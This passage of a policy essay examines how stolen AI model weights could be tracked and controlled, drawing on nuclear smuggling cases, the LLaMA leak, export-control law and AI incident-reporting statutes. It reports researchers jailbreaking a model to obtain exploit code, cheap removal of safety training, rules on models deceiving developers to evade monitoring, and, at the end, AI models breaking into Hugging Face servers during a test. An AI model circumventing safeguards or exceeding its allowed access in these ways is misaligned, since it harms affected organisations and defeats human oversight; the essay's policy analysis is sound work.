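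The searches wouldn't really be independent, because one arrest might produce a list of names that makes the others easier to find. But the last few holders are likely to be the most careful, and any of them can make a new copy during the search. A worse problem is that the police wouldn't know there were 20. They can stop looking for a gauge once they find it, but after finding 20 copies of a file they would have no way of knowing whether there was another.

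Even a cooperative holder can't show that every copy is gone. *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. Inspectors can watch a company erase a drive, but this doesn't prove that nobody made a backup earlier.

### The Khan network's bomb designs

Nuclear officials have already faced the problem of sensitive information that can be copied. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, ran a smuggling network that supplied the nuclear programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network sold information as well as equipment. According to the IAEA report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), in late 2001 or early 2002 Libya received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya handed them over after renouncing its weapons programme in December 2003, and they were stored abroad under IAEA seal.

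Much of the network's sensitive information, however, was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination", according to the report. Physical records can give a clue to what is missing, while a folder of computer files may not. Libya also had two boxes of microfiche with designs for other nuclear plants, and the inspectors suspected there had been more boxes because the numbers on them weren't consecutive.

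In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers and papers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had worked for the network. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that the encrypted files included warhead designs more advanced than Libya's and small enough to fit on Iranian or North Korean missiles. Switzerland had no nuclear weapons experts, so it asked the IAEA for help in 2006. The agency advised it to contact the United States or the five recognised nuclear powers as a group.

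On 14 November 2007, the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of the seized material, including copies. Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the government destroyed about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. IAEA officials oversaw the work. When the Swiss president announced the destruction the following May, he said the aim was to keep the designs away from terrorists. In *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, Crail quotes a diplomat who thought the Swiss could easily have guarded "a few CDs" and suspected them of hiding the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. The family did work for the CIA. The motive is still disputed, so the destruction may not have been purely an attempt at containment.

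Whatever the motive, destroying the drives couldn't show that nobody else had the designs. Albright quotes a senior IAEA official who said that others were bound to have received them and asked how the authorities could recover designs without knowing who had them. Investigators reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities.

The Swiss government hadn't even destroyed all its own copies. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found 39 forgotten binders in the prosecution service's archive, some containing weapon plans. The *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) of the Swiss parliament's oversight committees, the Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales, explains how they got there. In 2006 the federal police had copied their final report and its annexes for their own use and offered the prosecution service a set. The service's administrative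 staff accepted without the prosecutor's knowledge, then put the binders in the archive because there was no room elsewhere. Copies sent to two federal courts also escaped destruction.

The committees thought a careful review of procedures should have revealed the binders. Albright and Rietz are less surprised by the failure. The order's secrecy hampered a search across the government, and investigators had already shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, none of whom had to obey a Swiss cabinet order. The material could spread without smugglers because officials made many of the copies in the ordinary course of an investigation.

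The cabinet was more cautious with the rediscovered binders. It had an IAEA expert mark the sensitive papers and kept the copies until the criminal case was over. According to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*, officials then destroyed nearly all of the copies under IAEA supervision, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, and gave the agency a few documents on uranium enrichment. After the trial, Albright and Rietz still wrote of suspicions that the Tinners had secret designs.

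The original destruction also weakened the prosecution. The examining magistrate obtained copies of some of the destroyed files, but others were lost for good, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case*. In 2012 the court reluctantly accepted a plea bargain, partly because a full trial might have collapsed. Police who find a stolen model on a seized computer will also have to choose between destroying it and keeping it as evidence. It would probably be better to keep one well-guarded copy until the trial and log every working copy that investigators make, because the thief may still have a backup elsewhere even if the police destroy theirs.

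### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA, the family of language models that leaked from Meta in 2023, spread publicly and much faster. On 24 February Meta offered the weights to researchers at universities, government agencies and other organisations if they applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down.

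Other users soon put the model on Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked for the BitTorrent link to be added to Meta's own GitHub page. Meta sent takedown requests, but these couldn't remove the copies on people's own computers. A spokesperson said some had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. According to a Vice report cited by Fortune (2023), this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked.

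Every approved researcher who downloaded LLaMA had a complete copy, so any one of them could leak the whole model. If 200 people hold a file and each has a 99% chance of keeping it private, the chance that all of them do is about 13%. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the model's distribution. A nuclear regulator would expect the holder of a dangerous radioactive source to be able to answer such questions before any loss occurred.

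Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. If the owner keeps its licence terms after a leak, those terms mostly restrain people who obey licences. This is a reason to consider opening a leaked model to safety researchers, though that would also reward the leaker and help the file spread.

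The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the uses they could cite in June were milder. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on it, then taken it offline after it gave wrong and troubling answers. Some misuse probably went unnoticed. LLaMA was capable for early 2023 but is very weak by today's standards, so what followed its leak is poor evidence of what would follow a leak now.

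### What the thief still needs

Someone who obtains information may still be unable to use it. For about two years, Libya had instructions for making a nuclear weapon and, by its own account, did nothing with them. The IAEA concluded that Libya lacked the capabilities to design or manufacture the components. Libya had also obtained centrifuge design information and some parts from Khan in 1991, but it didn't successfully test a single centrifuge until 2000, partly because of a United Nations embargo.

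Stolen weights take much less work to use than a stolen weapon design. Someone with a design still needs a factory and nuclear material to build the weapon. Weights are already the finished product, and the machines that run them can be bought or rented. How well the comparison with nuclear material holds therefore depends on the scarcity of those machines and whatever else a thief needs.

**Chips and power.** The trillion-weight model needs 2 terabytes of memory just to load. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the thief would need 25 of them, plus the equipment to connect and cool them. A medium-sized company could afford that. Newer chips have more memory, so the thief would need fewer. But serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on a large project, takes a large data centre.

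The quantity that matters is therefore the quantity of chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an earlier paper's description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find it, deny it to people and measure it, as they can with plutonium. Computing power is also concentrated. According to figures collected in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China has about 15%, and only 30 countries host public cloud regions with suitable chips.

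But governments don't control chips nearly as tightly as plutonium. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If they cost $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to run about 200 copies of the trillion-weight model. A thief can also skip training, which *The Closing Window* argues is much easier to restrain than the use of models.

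Chips are hardly an obstacle to running small models. The smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes, which many ordinary computers can hold. Gomes notes that free tools let people run slimmed-down models on consumer hardware. He concludes that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain models this easy to copy, and wants safeguards built into the hardware instead. But people would keep using older machines without those safeguards for years.

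Tracking a stolen small model is probably hopeless once it has spread. It is also less often worth trying, because people can already download many small models and most thefts would add little to what they can do. The exception would be a small model trained for a specialised and dangerous task, with no public equivalent. Nearly all the protection for such a model has to come before the theft.

**Skilled people.** In 2023 CyberScoop reported that adapting LLaMA to harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical skill. That barrier is now weaker. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training for less than 20 cents. Running a very large model across many chips is still specialised work, but much of the software is public, and AI models, possibly including the stolen one, can do a growing share of the engineering.

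The developer can't correct a stolen copy of a model, and the thief can't get corrections or later versions without breaking in again. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to build a lasting business on the model, but it matters much less to someone planning a single attack.

Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a source stolen five years ago is still nearly as dangerous as it was. A model loses its lead over its competitors much faster. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly a factor of four each year. If this is right, matching a stolen model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $250 million after one year and $63 million after two.

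A tracking scheme for weights would therefore be most useful in the first weeks or months. But a stolen model doesn't become less capable when it falls behind its competitors. If it could help someone find flaws in software, it still can, and it gets safer only as defenders fix the flaws it would find. The progress that lowers the model's value also makes it cheaper to run, so more people can afford to use it. According to Gomes, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

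### When the thief is a state

Criminals with a large model need chips to run it, and in that respect the model is much like nuclear material. They have to buy or rent the hardware from somebody, and a supplier might notice. This similarity almost disappears for the United States or China. Both have the chips, the power and the engineers, so stealing a model would mostly save them time.

A major power would probably keep the stolen file secret in a guarded data centre. There might then be only one unauthorised copy, as with a stolen capsule, but no police force could seize it. The chance of recovering even that one copy would be close to zero, so the calculation for 20 holders wouldn't matter.

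Defense against such thieves therefore depends mainly on preventing the theft, and prevention is far from reliable. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Even the most advanced systems for keeping weights inside protected hardware depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The developer could also take the weights out itself, and *The Closing Window* says this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. That matters if a government orders a company to hand over a model, or if the company is the one breaking an agreement.

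Most states are in a weaker position than the two largest. Gomes writes that the vast majority of countries can't train or host the most advanced models. A government in one of them could steal a model it couldn't train, but to run it at scale it would still have to import chips or rent them abroad, which other countries might notice.

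## Export controls on goods, files and model weights

Export licensing matters for tracking stolen models because it determines who may lawfully hold an item and creates records of who received it, although it can't stop theft. Governments designed the system for machines and materials and later extended it to information. In June 2026 the United States used it for the first time to cut off access to an AI model, and the attempt lasted 18 days.

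### A controlled sale from start to finish

Suppose an American firm makes frequency converters, which control the speed of electric motors. Textile mills and plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges both use them. Before selling one to a foreign mill, the firm looks it up on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The code for these converters is 3A225, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. The entry specifies how powerful a converter must be for the entry to apply. The destination then determines whether the firm needs a licence.

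If it does, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the list. The application names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. Officials may visit the mill before they decide and again after delivery. According to the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, inspectors monitoring sensitive goods track items by serial number, assess the security of the storage site and confirm that each item is where the seller said it would be.

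Even an unlisted item may need a licence if the seller knows that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme. BIS can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of sale now needs a licence. The company must comply immediately.

An exporter must keep its records of each sale for five years. If it discovers that it broke the rules, it can report itself by sending a short initial notice and then a full account within 180 days. Reporting roughly halves the starting amount for a fine. Since 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also counted it against a company if it deliberately chose not to report a significant violation.

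The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) gives governments no such incentive to report losses, because the IAEA can't fine them. National regulators can fine companies, so a register of stolen models could copy the principle of penalizing a hidden loss more heavily than an admitted one.

### What governments tell each other

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on common lists and notify each other when they refuse a sale of listed dual-use goods, in case the buyer tries another country. Under the group's "no undercut" rule, other members should not approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting the government that refused it, though they can still approve it afterwards. The rule protects cautious exporters as well as security, because a government is more willing to refuse a sale if its competitors won't simply take the order.

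The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that began work in 1996, covers conventional weapons and a wide range of dual-use goods, including computers and software. A member doesn't have to consult anyone before approving a sale that another member has refused. If the refusal was within the past three years, however, it must tell the group about the approval, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60.

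Under bilateral agreements and the Nairobi Convention of 1977, a customs service can ask another for shipping documents or ask it to watch a particular company or cargo.

| Exchange | What it records | What it asks of other members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Refused sales of dual-use goods | Consult before approving an essentially identical sale |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Refused sales, individually for the more sensitive goods and in totals for the rest | Report any approval of a sale that another member recently refused |
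| Customs assistance | Shipments, traders and suspected smuggling, mostly on request | Help as far as national law allows |
| ITDB | Thefts, losses, finds and trafficking | Nothing |

Refusal notices list people who openly applied for a licence and were refused. They don't record thefts, but they may be a good guide to who wants an item. An investigator looking for a stolen model might well start with the organisations that had recently been refused a licence for it. Such a list would exist only if governments required licences for weights.

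China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to Wassenaar, so one of the two leading AI powers would not receive any notices that Wassenaar members exchanged about AI models. Russia belongs to both groups, and because both decide by consensus, it could block either from adding model weights to its control list.

### Information that crosses a border

Export law calls controlled information "technology". Emailing it abroad, carrying it abroad on a laptop and reading it over the telephone to someone abroad all count as exports.

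Under US law, showing or otherwise releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, 2026). Permanent residents are exempt. The European Union has no general equivalent, and its rules apply when the information leaves its territory. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in an interview that the Biden administration exempted most new technologies from the rule because of how it would affect American businesses (Schneider, *Emergency Pod*, 2026).

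Customs officers don't inspect emails, so enforcing export controls on files depends on companies policing themselves and on evidence found later. In 2008, for example, an American jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of exporting technical data from a military drone project. Roth had taken some of the data on a trip to China and had given a Chinese and an Iranian student access to more at the university. He was sentenced to four years in prison, but the information had already been disclosed.

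The regulations exempt published material, so sending a foreigner a paper that anyone can download doesn't require a licence. The exemption exists partly to protect free speech and partly because requiring a licence for something already public protects nothing. It is the biggest legal weakness in any plan to control stolen weights, because a thief can put them on the internet.

### The 3D-printed gun files

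The longest test of whether licensing works on a file already online involved plans for guns. In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for making a mostly plastic pistol, the Liberator, on a 3D printer. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the State Department, which licenses weapons exports, told the group to take the files down because letting foreigners download them might be an unlicensed export. The group complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that was unlikely to remove them at the department's request.

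People downloaded the file about 2,000 times an hour on average, so even a letter sent on the first afternoon would have come too late to recall it.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the restriction violated its right to free speech. The courts refused to suspend the restriction during the case. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2016 that any harm to the group's speech might be temporary, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever. In June 2018 the government changed its position and settled, agreeing to let the group publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs.

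The group began posting files again on 27 July 2018, and within days more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for an AR-15 rifle. Several states sued, and on 31 July a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect. The same court struck down the government's permission to publish in November 2019. In January 2020 the government moved most such files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's rules exempt published material, but the department added an exception for files ready for use in making the frame or receiver of a gun, which remain controlled even if someone has posted them online. An appeals court let the change go ahead in 2021.

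The government therefore ended up with a valid licence requirement, eight years after the Liberator files had spread beyond its control. The rule was more useful for files that weren't online yet, because an identifiable company with a lot to lose had to think before posting them. But it applied only to exports, and Wilson responded to the 2018 ruling by selling the files to American customers by post.

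A rule for weights should include an exception like Commerce's. Without one, a thief could argue that posting a stolen model had "published" it, leaving everyone else free to pass it on. A court might reject that argument because the thief had no right to publish the model, but it would be better to settle the question in the rule. The rule would also face the speech argument that Defense Distributed raised. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

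### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, late in the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of certain model weights. The weights were listed under a new entry, 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry covered closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

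Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with one trillion weights would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

The rule would not have covered the best-known leak, that of LLaMA. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/180 of the rule's threshold.

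It also had large exemptions. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one. That last exemption resembles the "marginal risk" test for judging how serious a theft is, and it meant that the control on a closed model would lapse when open models caught up.

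BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* let developers store the most advanced American weights abroad only under stringent security, which may have been its most useful feature against theft. The rule also listed a warning sign for computing providers, which were to take extra care when helping to train a controlled model for companies based in certain countries.

The rule was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors dated 12 May 2026, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule and that it was still legally in effect, though many accounts written after the announcement treat it as the end of the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule,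 including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The United States no longer has an entry specifically for model weights on its export control list. Its export rules still cover unlisted technology, so sending stolen weights to North Korea, or to a company on the US blacklist, would very probably be illegal. Sending them to an ordinary buyer in France might not break export law, though it could break laws on hacking and trade secrets. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that China, by contrast, was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

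### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was intended for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon used prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether abroad or in the United States.

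The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. According to the R Street Institute, it did so by midnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the ban could have blocked some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from using the model.

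The order was an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular customers in China, but never so broadly. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review identified two legal provisions in it. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, and doesn't obviously explain why the order also excluded Canadians. The letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

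David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique made it possible to operate a cyber weapon, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was minor. It later tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government doesn't seem to have published evidence against it. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases (ypyl, 2026, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*).

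The R Street Institute objected to the method, noting that an executive order signed ten days earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models. It also complained that Commerce had published no criteria and had left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, although the same technique worked on it. Anthropic and the government were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The charge of singling out Anthropic became weaker later that month, when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

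The government eased the order in two stages. On 26 June it issued a letter allowing named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", according to the letter as quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fortune reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. On 30 June a second letter ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

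By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster notice of serious ways around its safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the reason, but the government had also obtained a fix and a set of commitments, so the order may have ended because it had worked as leverage.

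The fix would not help if the weights were stolen, because the classifier isn't part of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so someone who stole the "safe" one would have most of what made the other dangerous.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a user in Paris queries a model hosted in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology." It is doubtful that export law covers such access.

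BIS's own interpretations are the best argument that existing export law doesn't cover remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says the bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on American servers, provided that foreign users couldn't download it or receive any code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't cover it.

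The deemed-export rule doesn't obviously help the government either, because it requires a "release" of technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, according to Harvard Law Review. Someone chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. Anthropic has often accused foreign companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a program a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatting with a model a release. This is a good reading of the rule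 but less reassuring as policy, since distillation at scale may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a controlled cyber weapon. But this would justify blocking those answers rather than the whole model, unless the company's filters didn't work. Just Security adds that the rules are hard to apply in practice because they are designed for discrete transfers between known parties, while a model produces unlimited answers for users who may be anonymous.

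A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew it a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

The doubts about whether export law covers hosted models don't apply to stolen weights. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release. A thief who sends weights abroad has exported them in the ordinary sense. So even if export law turned out not to cover hosted models at all, a government could still require a license to export weights.

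### The argument over chokepoints

The R Street Institute concludes from the Fable episode that "export controls can only function where physical chokepoints exist." A cloud service has no warehouse to inspect, and its customers sign up with an email address, can disguise their location with cheap software, and can forward the answers to anyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise object that governments can physically contain enriched uranium but not a deployed model. They add that cutting off access drives customers to foreign models, citing the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 as a free download the day after the order. Z.ai must have been preparing the model for much longer than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

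Khawam (2026) agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints."

The evidence better supports Khawam's position. The government convicted Roth without a physical chokepoint, and Anthropic switched off two models in under seven hours because of a letter. The government could find both Roth and Anthropic, and both had a lot to lose. The same was true of Defense Distributed, which is why it took its files down. Licensing had no effect on The Pirate Bay, where these conditions didn't hold. R Street is right that the government can't police millions of anonymous users through export law, but that doesn't rule out policing a few companies.

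For a stolen model, the promising places to intervene are therefore the developer before the theft, the sites that might host the file and the suppliers of the chips needed to run it. BIS seems to have reached a similar view about computing power. Its November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026) presents as closing a loophole in remote computing, controls shipments of chips rather than licensing each remote user. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries.

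### What licensing adds after a theft

A government can already prosecute someone who breaks into a company and copies its model. An export licence requirement would add charges against people who later obtain the copy. American regulations forbid anyone to buy, store, use or pass on an item knowing that it was exported illegally, and wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The United States applies these rules to American technology wherever it is. A holder in Moscow might avoid prosecution just by staying out of countries that would extradite them, but a cloud company with American customers, or an engineer hoping to work in California, would have more reason to comply.

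The word "knowing" limits these rules, because someone who downloads a renamed file from a forum can plausibly claim not to have known what it was. The charge becomes realistic only if there is a public notice that the model is stolen and a reliable way to recognise it.

Licensing also creates records. If Meta had needed licences to send LLaMA to foreign researchers, it would have had to keep a file on each transfer for five years, and could have answered some of the questions that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked after the leak. The records would have been incomplete, since giving a copy to an American in America is not an export. A government that wants to know where every authorised copy is should require an inventory, as nuclear regulators do, rather than rely on export records.

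Licensing would probably help most in acting against hosts. After a leak, the government could write to the main model-hosting sites and cloud companies, identify the file and tell them that passing it on is a violation, so they could no longer claim ignorance. A copyright complaint can also get a file removed, as Meta's did, but it depends on the owner being willing to act and on copyright covering weights, which is uncertain. An export order doesn't depend on either condition. The Anthropic letter suggests that a large company would comply the same day. That would probably be too late to catch the first copies, but it would leave fewer easy places to download the file.

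A serious drawback of export controls on weights is that they may discourage developers from reporting thefts. A developer that let a foreign contractor copy controlled weights, or stored them abroad without the required security, may have broken export law itself, so reporting the theft would mean reporting its own violation. The discount for voluntary disclosure helps, but a company that expects nobody to find out may still prefer silence to a smaller fine. A licensing rule for weights should therefore protect developers that promptly report a theft from penalties for honest mistakes, and keep the heavy penalties for developers that hide a theft.

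## Deciding which incidents to report, who reports and how fast

A hospital that loses a radioactive source normally has to tell its regulator even if nobody has been hurt, but an AI developer that loses a copy of its model weights often has no such duty. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, though most of these rules don't cover a theft until it leads to harm.

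A government that wants to learn of incidents sooner has to decide what triggers a report, who must send it to whom, and by when. It also has to decide what the report should contain, how to update it, and how to treat companies that do or don't report their own incidents.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

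1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

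The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, specifically lists the copying out of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

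| Rules | Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | To whom | Deadline for reportable incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No, unless the model took the weights itself and the fourth category applies | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
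| EU AI Act | Probably not | The European AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer has signed | The European AI Office | 5 days from becoming aware |

Illinois treats theft the same way as California because it uses the same definition. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with legislators, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Hochul described the agreement in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

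California and New York also have a faster rule for emergencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule doesn't apply to a theft that hasn't hurt anyone, however dangerous the model, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident.

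### Waiting for an injury

Arnold and Llerena object that a harm threshold defeats the purpose of reporting. If companies have to report only deaths and huge losses, governments learn little that they wouldn't have heard anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed.

The threshold is even less suitable for theft than their argument suggests. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy, so it may never learn that its model helped someone hurt people, and the law requires a report only if the injury resulted from the theft. The theft could therefore go unreported even after someone is hurt.

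New York nearly had a better rule. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original version, which listed unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident in its own right. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it or learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. Amendments that brought the law closer to California's removed unauthorised access as a separate reportable incident.

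Legislators have reason to prefer a harm threshold, because an injury is easier to establish than "increased risk" and a law that covers only grave events produces few reports. But unauthorised copying of weights is also fairly concrete, at least compared with deception by a model, so a theft trigger wouldn't bring in the vague concepts that make the fourth category so hard to apply.

Some of the research on incident reporting has the same gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) excludes cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes advanced AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power and aviation. But its proposed mandatory scheme applies after deployment, and the weights most worth stealing may belong to a model that the developer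 hasn't released.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal-only research model that OpenAI later called the main driver of the intrusion. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into customer accounts at two other services.

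Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to the police. It knew what the intruder had done, but not which model was responsible. OpenAI identified the model five days later.

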